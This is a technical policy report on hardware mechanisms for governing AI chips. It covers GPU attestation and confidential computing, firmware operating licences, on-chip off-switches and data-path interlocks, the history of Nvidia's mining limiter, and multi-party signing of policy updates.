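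The customer's software first checks a chain of five certificates leading from the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with an Nvidia server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It then requests the report, which has 64 records of hashes and other details of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and compares them with signed lists of expected values that Nvidia publishes. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU into its ready state.

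This ready state comes closest in the current design to a gate on computation, but the customer operates it. Customers use it to avoid sending secrets to a fake or compromised GPU. A customer who didn't care about that risk would have no reason to stop work after a failed check.

Attestation can fail even when no one has tampered with the GPU. An Nvidia advisory about Hopper describes failures caused by a legitimate repair, in which Nvidia sets fuses to permanently switch off a faulty memory channel so that the GPU can keep working normally. The repair changed the measurements, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 did not recognise the new values. Customers could fix this by updating the driver. If a regulator had made computation conditional on the same check, the mismatch would have shut down working accelerators whose owners had done nothing wrong.

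The documents also conflict over which processor signs the report. Nvidia's patents describe SEC2 signing it, while Nvidia staff said in a talk that the FSP does. The device's identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM, and the engineer in the forum thread says that an isolated part of the GSP's software does the signing. Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia moved signing from one processor to another as the design developed. They argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 does not affect security, because customers already have to trust both.

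That is a reasonable position for a cloud customer, but it would be less satisfactory for a government wanting to inspect the code that handles the key, or for a designer wanting to add a licence check beside it. Both would need to know which processor to look at, and at present they would have to ask Nvidia.

### What the study found

The researchers tested the system against an attacker who controls the server but not the customer's virtual machine. Such an attacker can read and alter the shared memory through which the GPU and the virtual machine exchange data. The researchers examined six routes that data takes through this memory and found that most of the contents were encrypted but some of the surrounding information was exposed.

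The clearest leak was in the driver's commands to the GSP. The commands are encrypted, but their headers and queue positions are not, so an attacker could follow what the GPU was doing. By changing this information, the attacker might also be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. Transfer times also leaked information, since large transfers took measurably longer than small ones. SEC2 checks that a command to wipe memory is genuine, but it cannot encrypt its signal that the wipe is finished, so an attacker could tamper with that signal.

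Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the exposed information and making transfer times less revealing. They reported all their findings to Nvidia. None of the leaks directly exposed a customer's data or model weights. However, CUDA handles those transfers, and the researchers could not inspect its internals, so they could not assess the security of the route that matters most to many customers.

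The study did not cover some attacks. Confidential computing is not designed to stop the operator from cutting off a customer's access, and Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside.

### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Large AI models need many GPUs working together. Hopper can assign eight GPUs to one confidential virtual machine, but it does not encrypt the NVLink connections between them. Blackwell does. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of how confidential computing affects speed and cost, reports that the H100 also leaves its high-bandwidth memory unencrypted and that Blackwell's B100 fixes this. The claim about the B100's memory is less certain, because the study did not test a B100 and Nvidia's white paper mentions encryption of Blackwell's links but not of its memory.

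Blackwell can also, in principle, encrypt traffic on the PCIe connection, which would avoid copying everything through shared memory, where the H100 leaked information. The main processor and the software must also support this. Linux gained initial support in February 2026. According to Gu and colleagues, both generations still copied traffic through shared memory as of Nvidia's version 590 driver.

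The evidence conflicts on whether the start-up sequence changed with Blackwell. Gu and colleagues read the driver's code as showing that, from Blackwell onwards, either SEC2 or the FSP can start the GSP. Linux kernel documentation describes a single sequence for Hopper and Blackwell, which the FSP controls without SEC2. Different Blackwell products might use different sequences, though neither source says so. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the procedure a customer follows to check a single GPU as identical to Hopper's.

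The kernel documentation also describes a way to change a GPU's behaviour without new firmware. The FSP accepts requests to read or modify settings, which Nvidia calls knobs, for functions including confidential mode and the NVLink configuration. Each knob has a value for the current session and a stored value for later startups. A governance scheme might use something similar to change a chip's limits, but its designers would first have to decide who could authorise a change.

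These protections are now fast enough for commercial use. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a test of a 397-billion-parameter language model on a Blackwell Ultra system with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the input length. NVIDIA was testing its own product, and the figures don't cover training.

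Vera Rubin NVL72, the next platform, extends the protected environment to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and encrypts the links between them. Nvidia says the platform is in full production. Its attestation covers the processors, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload, and Nvidia says attestation can also work at sites with no outside connection. That could suit a government that doesn't want its data centres to contact an American company's servers, although the reference values would still come from Nvidia.

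Attesting a rack is harder than attesting a single GPU, because the checker must also confirm that all the parts belong to the same machine. Otherwise a genuine GPU somewhere else might respond in place of a suspect one. In the summary of a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both at Nvidia, listed such relay and substitution attacks among the industry's open problems.

### Google and AMD

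Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and runs them in its own data centres. It also makes a security chip called Titan. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* explains that Titan can be paired with a main processor, a BMC or a machine-learning accelerator. Titan sits between the processor and the flash memory that stores the processor's start-up firmware. It physically prevents the processor from starting by holding it in reset until it has verified that firmware.

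An attacker with access to the circuit board may be able to tamper with the slow connection between an external chip like Titan and the processor it guards. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, Google therefore pairs Titan with Caliptra, the open-source root of trust built into chips such as main processors, GPUs and TPUs.

Google also restricts what some of its accelerators run. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that answers users' AI requests on TPUs while hiding their data from Google's staff. Only workloads that pass attestation run on the service's machines. Administrators cannot log in to run their own commands, and Google's systems allow only signed, authorised code. Google publishes hashes of the service's programs in a public ledger.

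This is a working example of signature checks that cover the workload as well as the firmware. But as with Google's other checks on its own machines, the owner wants the check to succeed. Much of the enforcement also depends on Google's data-centre software and guarded buildings, which a buyer of accelerators could replace with its own.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service for private AI requests, now runs on Google's servers using Titan chips, Intel's confidential computing and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple is trusting this hardware to keep its users' data from the company that operates it, which is the purpose of confidential computing.

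AMD's marketing material for its MI350 accelerators is much less detailed. It lists secure boot, secure updates, attestation based on an industry standard, and protection for the links between GPUs. For confidential AI, AMD recommends combining an MI350P with its EPYC server processors, which can encrypt a virtual machine's memory. The material suggests that AMD's accelerators have many of the same basic functions as Nvidia's, but it doesn't show which processor checks which firmware or how hard the checks would be to bypass.

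### Signed firmware, unsigned workloads

Nvidia's signature requirement covers only the GPU's firmware. Users supply the programs that perform the GPU's calculations, called kernels, and can write new ones at any time without anyone's approval. Nvidia also wants users' existing kernels to run unchanged in confidential mode. A GPU that has passed every start-up check can therefore still be used to train a prohibited AI model.

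SEC2's checks on commands verify that each command came from the customer and that the server's operator did not alter it. The keys for these checks come from a secret that the customer's virtual machine and the GPU established at start-up. Any customer can therefore make any command pass, so the checks do not provide the missing control.

Confidential computing can even make oversight harder. A cloud company might otherwise inspect a customer's code to see whether it trains a large model, but one of Nvidia's stated goals is to prevent this by keeping the customer's code and data unreadable to the host. The cloud company would still know how many GPUs the customer had rented and for how long, and might learn a little from leaks like those on the H100. It would need the customer's cooperation to learn anything more specific, for example by having the customer use attestation to prove which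 program was running.

The protection also assumes that the operator and the customer are different parties, but a large AI developer with its own data centre is both. It controls the server and the virtual machine, and the virtual machine has full authority to configure the GPU. The developer can also leave confidential mode off. The firewalls and encryption therefore do not limit what it computes.

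Even this developer cannot sign new firmware for the GSP, which initialises the GPU and manages its resources. Nvidia could therefore try to impose limits through that firmware, without approving each program that users write.

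## How a coprocessor can withhold computation

A secure coprocessor can stop an accelerator at several points between power-on and when results leave the chip. Early controls are the simplest to build and protect, but the coprocessor has almost no information at that stage about the work the owner plans to run. Later controls can use more information but require bigger changes to the chip.

| Stopping point | What the coprocessor can distinguish | How easily designers can isolate it |
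|---|---|---|
| Holding the chip in reset | Which chip it is and whether its firmware and licence are valid, but nothing about the work | Easily, since it needs only one signal, although an owner may be able to reach a wire on the circuit board |
| Refusing firmware | Approved firmware from altered or outdated firmware | Easily, because the check comes before the main firmware runs |
| Limiting clocks | How much work the chip does | Fairly easily, though ordinary power-management firmware also needs the clock controls |
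| Closing the command queue | Who is submitting work, how much and possibly which programs | With difficulty, because complex firmware manages the queue and constantly exchanges messages with the host |
| Gating data paths | Where data comes from and goes, and with further analysis what the chip is computing | With most difficulty, because the gate has to keep up with the chip's traffic |

Google's Titan chip holds processors in reset until it has verified their firmware, and Nvidia's Foundation Security Processor controls whether the GPU System Processor (GSP) starts. Both act only at start-up. An accelerator that passes these checks could run for months without restarting, so enforcing a rule sooner requires a way to interrupt a running chip. The GSP is one candidate for doing this on Nvidia's accelerators. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that it has full access to the GPU, including the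 memory controllers, so new firmware could probably make it close the queues.

A coprocessor can also slow a chip down instead of stopping it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre GPU, to find which restrictions slow language models most. They tested prefill, in which a model processes the whole prompt at once, separately from decode, in which it produces the answer piece by piece. The table shows some results from cutting a resource to an eighth of normal or making a delay eight times longer.

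| Restriction | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Slower clock for the chip's internal network | 87% | 59% |
| Smaller cache, the fast memory that the chip's cores share | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay in reaching that cache | 3% | 80% |

They set clock cuts aside as too indiscriminate. The memory restrictions were more selective, and generally slowed six other programs, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics, much less than they slowed the language models. Switching off cores slowed almost everything. Each restriction needs about 10,000 one-bit storage cells or fewer, and even the slowest took full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

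These restrictions depend on how a program uses memory, so they cannot distinguish a licensed language model from an unlicensed one. An owner with enough chips could also make up for the slowdown. If each chip loses 80% of its speed, five of them could roughly replace one unrestricted chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a harsher proposal from the research organisation RAND, in which a GPU falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires.

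### An operating licence in firmware

Petrie's 2024 design works out how an operating licence could run on existing chips. It aims only to switch chips on or off, so it measures usage in clock cycles, which every AI chip can count and which correspond closely to running time. The licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, with three fields:

- the ID of the chip that may use it
- a licence number
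- the number of clock cycles it allows.

After secure boot, the chip's firmware follows these steps:

1. It looks for a licence in the chip's non-volatile memory. Ideally the owner stores several there, so that work need not stop when one runs out.
2. It makes four checks. The device ID must match the chip's own, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has already used, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for example), and the signature must match the regulator's public key.
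3. If no licence passes, the chip reports this and refuses to compute until it receives a valid one.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records its number as used, adds the allowed cycles to a meter and works normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Each new licence must have a higher number than the last, so the chip only has to remember the highest number it has used. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature protects the key from being changed by the owner. The manufacturer could still replace the key in a later firmware release.

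Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At an assumed speed of 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, it would last:

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

A data centre running 100,000 such chips constantly would use about 15,000 licences a day, so the owner and the regulator would have to automate most of the process.

The meter loses its remaining cycles whenever the chip powers off. Saving the balance would require rewritable memory that the owner cannot alter. Otherwise, the owner could copy the memory while the balance was high and restore the copy later. The record of used licences has the same weakness, and Petrie suggests keeping it in fuses. A chip might have only tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last about 22 months at 6.8 days per licence, or less if restarts wasted some. Licences that covered more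 cycles would make the bits last longer, but the chips would also run longer after a regulator stopped issuing licences.

A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a random number at every start and wait for the regulator to sign it. This would prevent the owner from reusing an old reply, but every restart would require contact with the regulator. With either version, owners might stockpile unused licences in case the regulator later stopped issuing them. Before sending more, the regulator could require attestation that the chip had used its earlier licences.

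Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important: firmware verification with anti-rollback, and non-volatile memory that is difficult for the owner to modify. Attestation, several independent usage meters and tamper protection rank next. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 mentions code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. Petrie infers from this that the chip already has the essential features.

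That inference is plausible, but the brief attributes these functions to the external root of trust, which only some boards have, and the host supplies the GSP's firmware separately. It is also unclear how the GPU prevents rollback of that firmware, or how much secure memory remains for recording licences.

Chip companies already use a milder form of licensing. Byrne's *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* describes an Intel programme that lets buyers of some server processors activate disabled features after purchase. Customers who don't pay lose only the extra features. O'Gara and colleagues treat licences for whole AI chips as a possible future measure, either if the risks of AI development warrant it or for less trusted buyers.

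An attacker with physical access might target a few critical points in the firmware design by falsifying the signals that reach the meter, running work without triggering the usage check, or disabling the halt. Petrie suggests comparing several meters to catch false readings, and tying the usage check to an operation the chip must perform often. Protecting the halt would depend on how the manufacturer implements it.

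### Thousands of separate checks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie's 2025 follow-up, would spread the check across thousands of small security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as addition or a switch that sends data left or right. It works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the logic it controls does not work.
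2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for a single use, and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. To approve further use, the authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block verifies the signature, using a public key built permanently into its circuit, and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls.

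An owner cannot reuse a licence because the next nonce will be different. The block holds no secret key for an attacker to extract, and it needs no record of past licences. To shut down a chip, the authoriser stops signing licences. This works even on a smuggled chip in a shielded room, which a shutdown signal would never reach.

Most of each block consists of the circuit that verifies signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that comes to 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the cost of 10,000 blocks would be:

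10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

This is the blocks' share of the chip's transistors. Their share of its area would be similar if they were packed about as densely as everything else, although fitting so many of them among the other circuits could complicate the layout.

The number of blocks matters because an attacker has to defeat a great many checks without breaking the logic beside them, whereas attackers usually need to find only one weak point. If an attack on one block works 99.9% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of defeating all 10,000 blocks is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Petrie would also place the security transistors beside the essential ones, so that cutting into a block would risk ruining the chip.

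Real attacks may not be independent, though. A flaw in the common design, a break in the signature algorithm or a stolen signing key could defeat every block at once. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. Such a block would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence would have to contain 50 of them, which the block would choose at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would typically have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence. If the block allowed one guess per second, trying all 2^25 combinations would take about a year.

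An attacker may also not need to unlock the whole chip. Manufacturers routinely sell accelerators with a few faulty cores switched off, so someone who unlocked most of a chip might be able to avoid using the rest. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must defeat every block and in another that a majority would be enough. The number needed would depend on how many blocks control each route through the chip, and Petrie recommends auditing the layout to make sure that every route is controlled by several blocks.

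Another weakness, according to Ansari, is that the blocks are physically exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Honest owners would worry that a fault in the blocks could stop a chip they were entitled to use. They would also worry that a back door could hide stolen data in the 160 kilobytes of random-looking numbers that 10,000 blocks would send out with each round of requests.

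The design remains unbuilt. In April 2026 Ansari placed hardware off-switches among mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

### An interlock on the data path

Petrie and Aarne's FlexHEG proposal instead places one larger guarantee processor where data enters and leaves the accelerator. They call this part the interlock. All data and instructions have to pass through it, or through a buffer that it can read, so it can inspect them or hold them back. Because the interlock does not need to rely on the accelerator's own reports, its designers could treat the accelerator as a black box and adapt the interlock to chips from different companies.

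The closer the interlock is to the accelerator's core, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne made rough estimates of what it would cost to encrypt the traffic on three of the H100's paths:

| Path | Data per second | Share of the chip's computing power needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its main memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| NVLink, between GPUs | 900 GB | 3% |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

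Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce these overheads. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card among devices that others could add without redesigning the GPU. Current cards can handle about 100 GB per second, and Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers' virtual machines. But data that moves between GPUs over NVLink does not pass through the network card, so the card would also need to read the GPUs' memory. When Petrie and Aarne were writing, Nvidia's confidential mode blocked third-party devices from reading that memory.

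An interlock could stop an accelerator by refusing to pass on instructions, or isolate it by withholding encryption keys. Each guarantee processor would encrypt outgoing data with its own session key and share that key only with approved recipients, so a regulator could confine a training run to a fixed set of chips.

The interlock could also count arithmetic operations rather than clock cycles. Some AI rules use the number of operations that went into a model as a rough indicator of its capability. A count on one chip misses the work done on others, but adding the chips' totals together can count the same work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each interlock keeps a separate total for every accelerator that could have contributed to its data and attaches this log to everything it sends. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own log and keeps the higher total for those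 already listed.

For example, suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries for A and B give the correct total, 3,000. A log with entries for a million accelerators would take up only about 30 megabytes.

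A developer could try to get around a cap by saving a partly trained model and loading it later as ordinary outside data. The interlock could require an auditor to vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or accept the data only after a long delay. With a cap of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10^27 by chaining runs would take more than two years.

A single guarantee processor is easier to enclose against tampering than thousands of scattered blocks. But Ansari points out that it is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic goes through one. The FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures only power use, which is much easier than handling all of a chip's traffic.

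### Allowing only approved programs

Licences and meters control whether a chip computes and how much. A stricter system would also control which programs it runs, as phones and game consoles do. An iPhone normally runs only applications signed under Apple's authority, and a console runs only games that its manufacturer has approved. Both show that signature checks can work on millions of devices whose owners might prefer to run something else. However, these checks do not prevent people from exploiting flaws in signed programs. On several consoles, hobbyists ran unapproved software by loading a doctored saved game into a flawed game whose signature remained valid.

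Accelerators are harder to control in this way because their programs change often. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, can generate and compile new kernels while a program is running, so a regulator cannot examine and sign those kernels in advance. The regulator could instead sign the compiler and have the chip accept its output, but the compiler would also compile prohibited programs. Apple faces a smaller version of this problem because web browsers compile code from websites at run time. It has largely restricted run-time compilation to browsers. A similar restriction would not help with accelerators, because ordinary AI work relies on run-time compilation.

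Another option is to approve a small library of operations and block everything else. Petrie and Aarne think this is feasible because accelerators perform relatively few kinds of operation. But most AI models rely on the same ones, mainly multiplications of large tables of numbers, so a developer could train a prohibited model using only approved operations.

The coprocessor would therefore have to judge the computation as a whole, and mathematics limits how well any inspector can do this. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to any question about what a program computes, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. So any automatic inspector must sometimes give a wrong answer or fail to give one.

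Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for AI workloads, many of which are simpler than programs in general. A developer could declare a workload in advance as a compute graph, which lists every operation and the data it uses. If the graph is fixed and finite, an inspector can examine every step. This would work for a model that always performs the same sequence of operations, but not for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses different parts of its network depending on the data.

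For such models, the guarantee processor could record each operation as it happens and check the record periodically. It could also recompute random samples to confirm that the accelerator did what the record shows. This avoids having to predict what a program will do, but a violation may be well under way before a check finds it. The records also grow quickly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte of records per second, assuming each runs only ten kernels a second.

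A coprocessor with a complete record of the chip's arithmetic, but not its data, could enforce a limit on model size or the number of operations. A ban on training models to design weapons would be much harder to enforce, because the same arithmetic could serve a permitted purpose with different data.

Classifiers, which look for patterns typical of certain workloads, need less information. Ansari reports that classifiers using measurements such as power consumption and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That could be accurate enough for deciding whom to audit, but a system that shut down chips automatically would need to make far fewer errors. Researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers on workloads designed to fool them. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner willing to be caught could keep altering a program until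 it passed, although the alterations might make it less efficient.

Developers could avoid some of these problems by working only through a restricted framework that makes certain prohibited computations impossible to write. They would have less freedom to experiment, which would matter most in research. Approval is more practical for running a finished model, since its code and weights change less often. Petrie suggests that future security blocks might accept licences for particular model weights or workloads, but has not worked out a design.

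### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried to restrict one kind of work on chips its customers own. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for gamers. Miners earned money by computing hashes, and a card's hash rate is the number it computes per second. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the drivers for its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate by about half, and that Nvidia would sell miners a separate line of cards.

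AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (2021) warned that miners would need to hack only one driver, which would then work on every RTX 3060. Nvidia's Bryan Del Rizzo said the hash rate limit did not depend on the driver alone. Notebookcheck quoted him describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS.

Nvidia itself caused the first major failure in March 2021, when it released driver 470.05 to developers and Windows testers without noticing that the driver lacked part of the limiter. Nvidia said it had accidentally included code meant for internal development. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, notes that the card accepted the driver because it was a genuine Nvidia release with a valid signature. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already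 copied it, and it had no expiry date. The damage was limited because some other checks still worked and the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

Nvidia then introduced a revised limiter and extended it to nearly all cards in the same series. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that by August 2021, developers at the mining company NiceHash had found a way to recover 70% of full mining speed. Other programs used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency at the same time.

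In May 2022 NiceHash released software that restored full speed on almost all the restricted cards, except two models with a newer version of the limiter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested the software on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose hash rate rose from 77 million to about 108 million hashes per second. Ethereum stopped relying on mining that September, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) found the following month that Nvidia's latest driver no longer limited mining.

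Nvidia had an easier task than an AI regulator would have. It needed to recognise only one published algorithm, which miners could not change and still mine Ethereum. People also had little to gain by getting around the limit, since an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day in March 2021, yet most of the cards lost their protection within 15 months. A developer with thousands of restricted accelerators would have far more to gain and many more ways to disguise the work.

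The mining limiter's record is weaker evidence against plain operating licences, which Petrie expects to be simpler to build than the limiter because the chip does not have to identify what it is running. An expiring licence might even have limited the effects of the mistake with driver 470.05, since Nvidia could have refused to renew the licence of any card whose owner had not installed a corrected version.

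## How signed policy updates reach the chip and who signs them

A regulator can change a chip's rules each time it renews the chip's licence. The chip must be able to tell a genuine change from one its owner forged, so changes arrive as signed messages. There are three kinds of message, each with a different purpose.

| Message | What it changes | What someone could do with a forged one |
|---|---|---|
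| New firmware | Anything the coprocessor does, including how it checks later messages | Remove every rule |
| Parameter file | A few values, within bounds that the firmware sets | Loosen or tighten the rules within those bounds |
| Licence | How long one chip may run, and possibly the oldest firmware it may use | Keep an unlicensed chip running |

A parameter file could set the largest training run that a chip will join. If the firmware accepts any cap from 10^25 to 10^27 operations, a new parameter file could lower the cap from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 without changing any code. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change within fixed bounds could need fewer signatures than new firmware.

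Firmware needs the strictest approval because it can remove the bounds or stop checking licences. The manufacturer signs the firmware on current accelerators, so the scheme would still depend on the manufacturer's key even if five governments jointly signed every licence.

### One update from start to finish

In a scheme like FlexHEG, the lower cap might reach a chip as follows:

1. **Drafting.** The signers agree on the change. Engineers write a file containing the new value, the chip models it covers, a version number and an expiry date.
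2. **Signing.** Each signer checks the file and signs its hash inside a hardware security module. A parameter file takes minutes to check. For new firmware, a careful signer would review the source code and compile it independently, to confirm that the result matches the file exactly.
3. **Delivery.** The chip's owner downloads the file or carries it in on a storage device. Nobody has to trust the delivery channel, because any alteration would invalidate the signatures.
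4. **Verification.** The guarantee processor hashes the file and checks the signatures one at a time. It ignores unknown signers and counts each signer only once. If enough signatures are valid, it checks that the version is newer than the current one and that the value is within bounds.
5. **Activation.** The processor saves the new rules beside the old ones and switches over, perhaps after a restart. It then raises its stored minimum version, which prevents the owner from switching back.
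6. **Attestation.** The device proves to the regulator which firmware and which version of the rules it is now running.

Intel's Management Engine follows a simpler version of this process. Intel alone approves the engine's firmware, but Intel leaves delivery to computer manufacturers, which is one reason fixes can be slow to reach users.

### Making an unwilling owner update

An owner who dislikes a new rule can choose not to install it. This doesn't matter if the chips only provide attestation, since their reports will show which rules they are running. But if the chips are meant to enforce the rules, a new rule has no effect on a chip until it is installed.

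*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to Petrie and Aarne's report, considers whether states could rely on attestation and threaten to retaliate against any state that fell behind on updates. If chips allowed rollback, a state could install an update, attest to it and then secretly return to the old version. Even if chips blocked rollback, a state could delay its own installation until its rivals had finished theirs, and would then have the only chips able to break the new rule.

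Petrie and Aarne propose putting a minimum version number in each licence. Suppose a regulator releases version 8 and names it as the minimum in every licence it signs from then on. An owner still running version 7 can use up the current licence, but the next one will not work until version 8 is on the chip.

The expiry date can also go in the rules themselves, as in the drafting step above. All chips then have the same deadline, so nobody can single out one owner. Licences for individual chips let a regulator act against a smuggler without affecting anyone else, but the regulator could use the same power against a political opponent.

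Neither method can force the first update onto chips already in use, because their existing firmware does not require a licence. Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to install the update if they can. Otherwise, governments could make installation a condition of favourable treatment in future export applications, and manufacturers might make it a condition of the warranty.

### Ninety days or seven

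Short licences bring new rules into force sooner but make owners more dependent on the regulator. The table compares two licence lengths for a data centre with 100,000 chips, assuming that licences expire on fixed dates and that the owner delays every update as long as possible.

| | 90-day licence | 7-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| Longest delay before a new rule takes effect | 90 days | 7 days |
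| Average delay, with renewal dates spread evenly | 45 days | 3.5 days |
| Licences needed per day | About 1,100 | About 14,300 |

A 90-day licence could last long enough to finish a large training run under the old rules. But with a 7-day licence, an attacker who kept the regulator's signing service offline for a week could stop every chip in the data centre. Owners could reduce this risk by renewing early. A chip that received a new 7-day licence every day would always have at least six days left, but the data centre would need 100,000 licences a day.

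*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests terms of about a month for the earliest firmware, so that owners have to install fixes quickly, and longer terms once the firmware is stable. Terms could shorten again if AI development became so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

Fixed expiry dates prevent owners from stockpiling licences, but Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles instead, so owners could save licences for later. Each saved licence would still specify the minimum firmware version that applied when the regulator signed it, so four unused 90-day licences could keep a chip on old firmware for almost a year of running time.

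### Sites without a connection

Some data centres keep their chips off the internet for security. Licences can still reach these chips on a memory stick, because a signature is valid however it is delivered. Petrie writes that in the simplest version, the owner could collect the chips' ID numbers and email them to the regulator.

Frequent deliveries by hand would be tedious, so Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A diode could let licences into the site without letting secrets out. This works for Petrie's numbered licences but not for the security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which have to send out random numbers first. Attestation also needs an outward path. Without one, a regulator would have to trust the chip to enforce the minimum version, with no evidence that it had.

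For outages, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last at least several days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. It also considers what would happen if an attacker destroyed every copy of the regulator's signing key: the chips would use up their remaining licences and then stop permanently. Encrypted backups in several places would guard against this, but each additional copy is another target for thieves.

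### Approval by several parties

Splitting authority among several signers protects against key theft and loss. In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, *n* parties each have their own key, and the chip accepts a message that at least *k* of them have signed.

Take a 3-of-5 scheme in which each key has a 2% chance of theft and a 5% chance of loss in a year, all independent. A thief needs at least three keys. There are ten ways to choose three keys from five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five, so the chance of losing a quorum to thieves is:

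10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008%

The honest signers can no longer reach a quorum if they lose three or more keys:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

With a single key, the risks would be 2% and 5%. Other quorums exchange one risk for the other:

| Signatures needed, out of 5 | Yearly chance that thieves get enough keys | Yearly chance that too few keys remain |
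|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 23% |

These figures are too optimistic because real risks are correlated. The five signers might buy the same model of security module, hire the same contractor or face the same hostile intelligence agency. Even a 0.1% yearly chance of a flaw exposing all five keys together would raise the risk of theft in the 3-of-5 scheme roughly 14-fold, to about 0.11%. Using different equipment and staff for each key would reduce the correlation.

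Requiring a quorum of signers doesn't help if they all approve the same bad file. Someone who hides a flaw in the source code, or deceives the experts all the signers rely on to review it, can obtain valid signatures without stealing a key.

### What the signers could do to each other

For an international agreement, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* starts with a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, who must all sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules lasts for a limited time, such as three months, and a majority can extend it if the group cannot agree on a replacement.

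Requiring every signature prevents the group from turning the rules against one member, but it also lets the member most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be. A supermajority could act faster, but it might slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one rival, or threaten to do so unless that rival shared its technology. According to the report, major states will therefore probably insist on a veto. Smaller states could share one vote.

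The system needs extensions because a veto combined with an expiry date would let any approver shut down the whole system. The most dangerous case is a state that has secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips. It could refuse to sign anything, wait for everyone else's chips to lock, and keep using its own.

But if a single approver could extend the old rules, a state could publicly agree to stricter ones and secretly sign an extension for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring a majority makes this harder, although in a group of three, two members could still withhold their signatures to extract concessions from the third. Another possibility is to keep each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions, but nobody has worked out the details.

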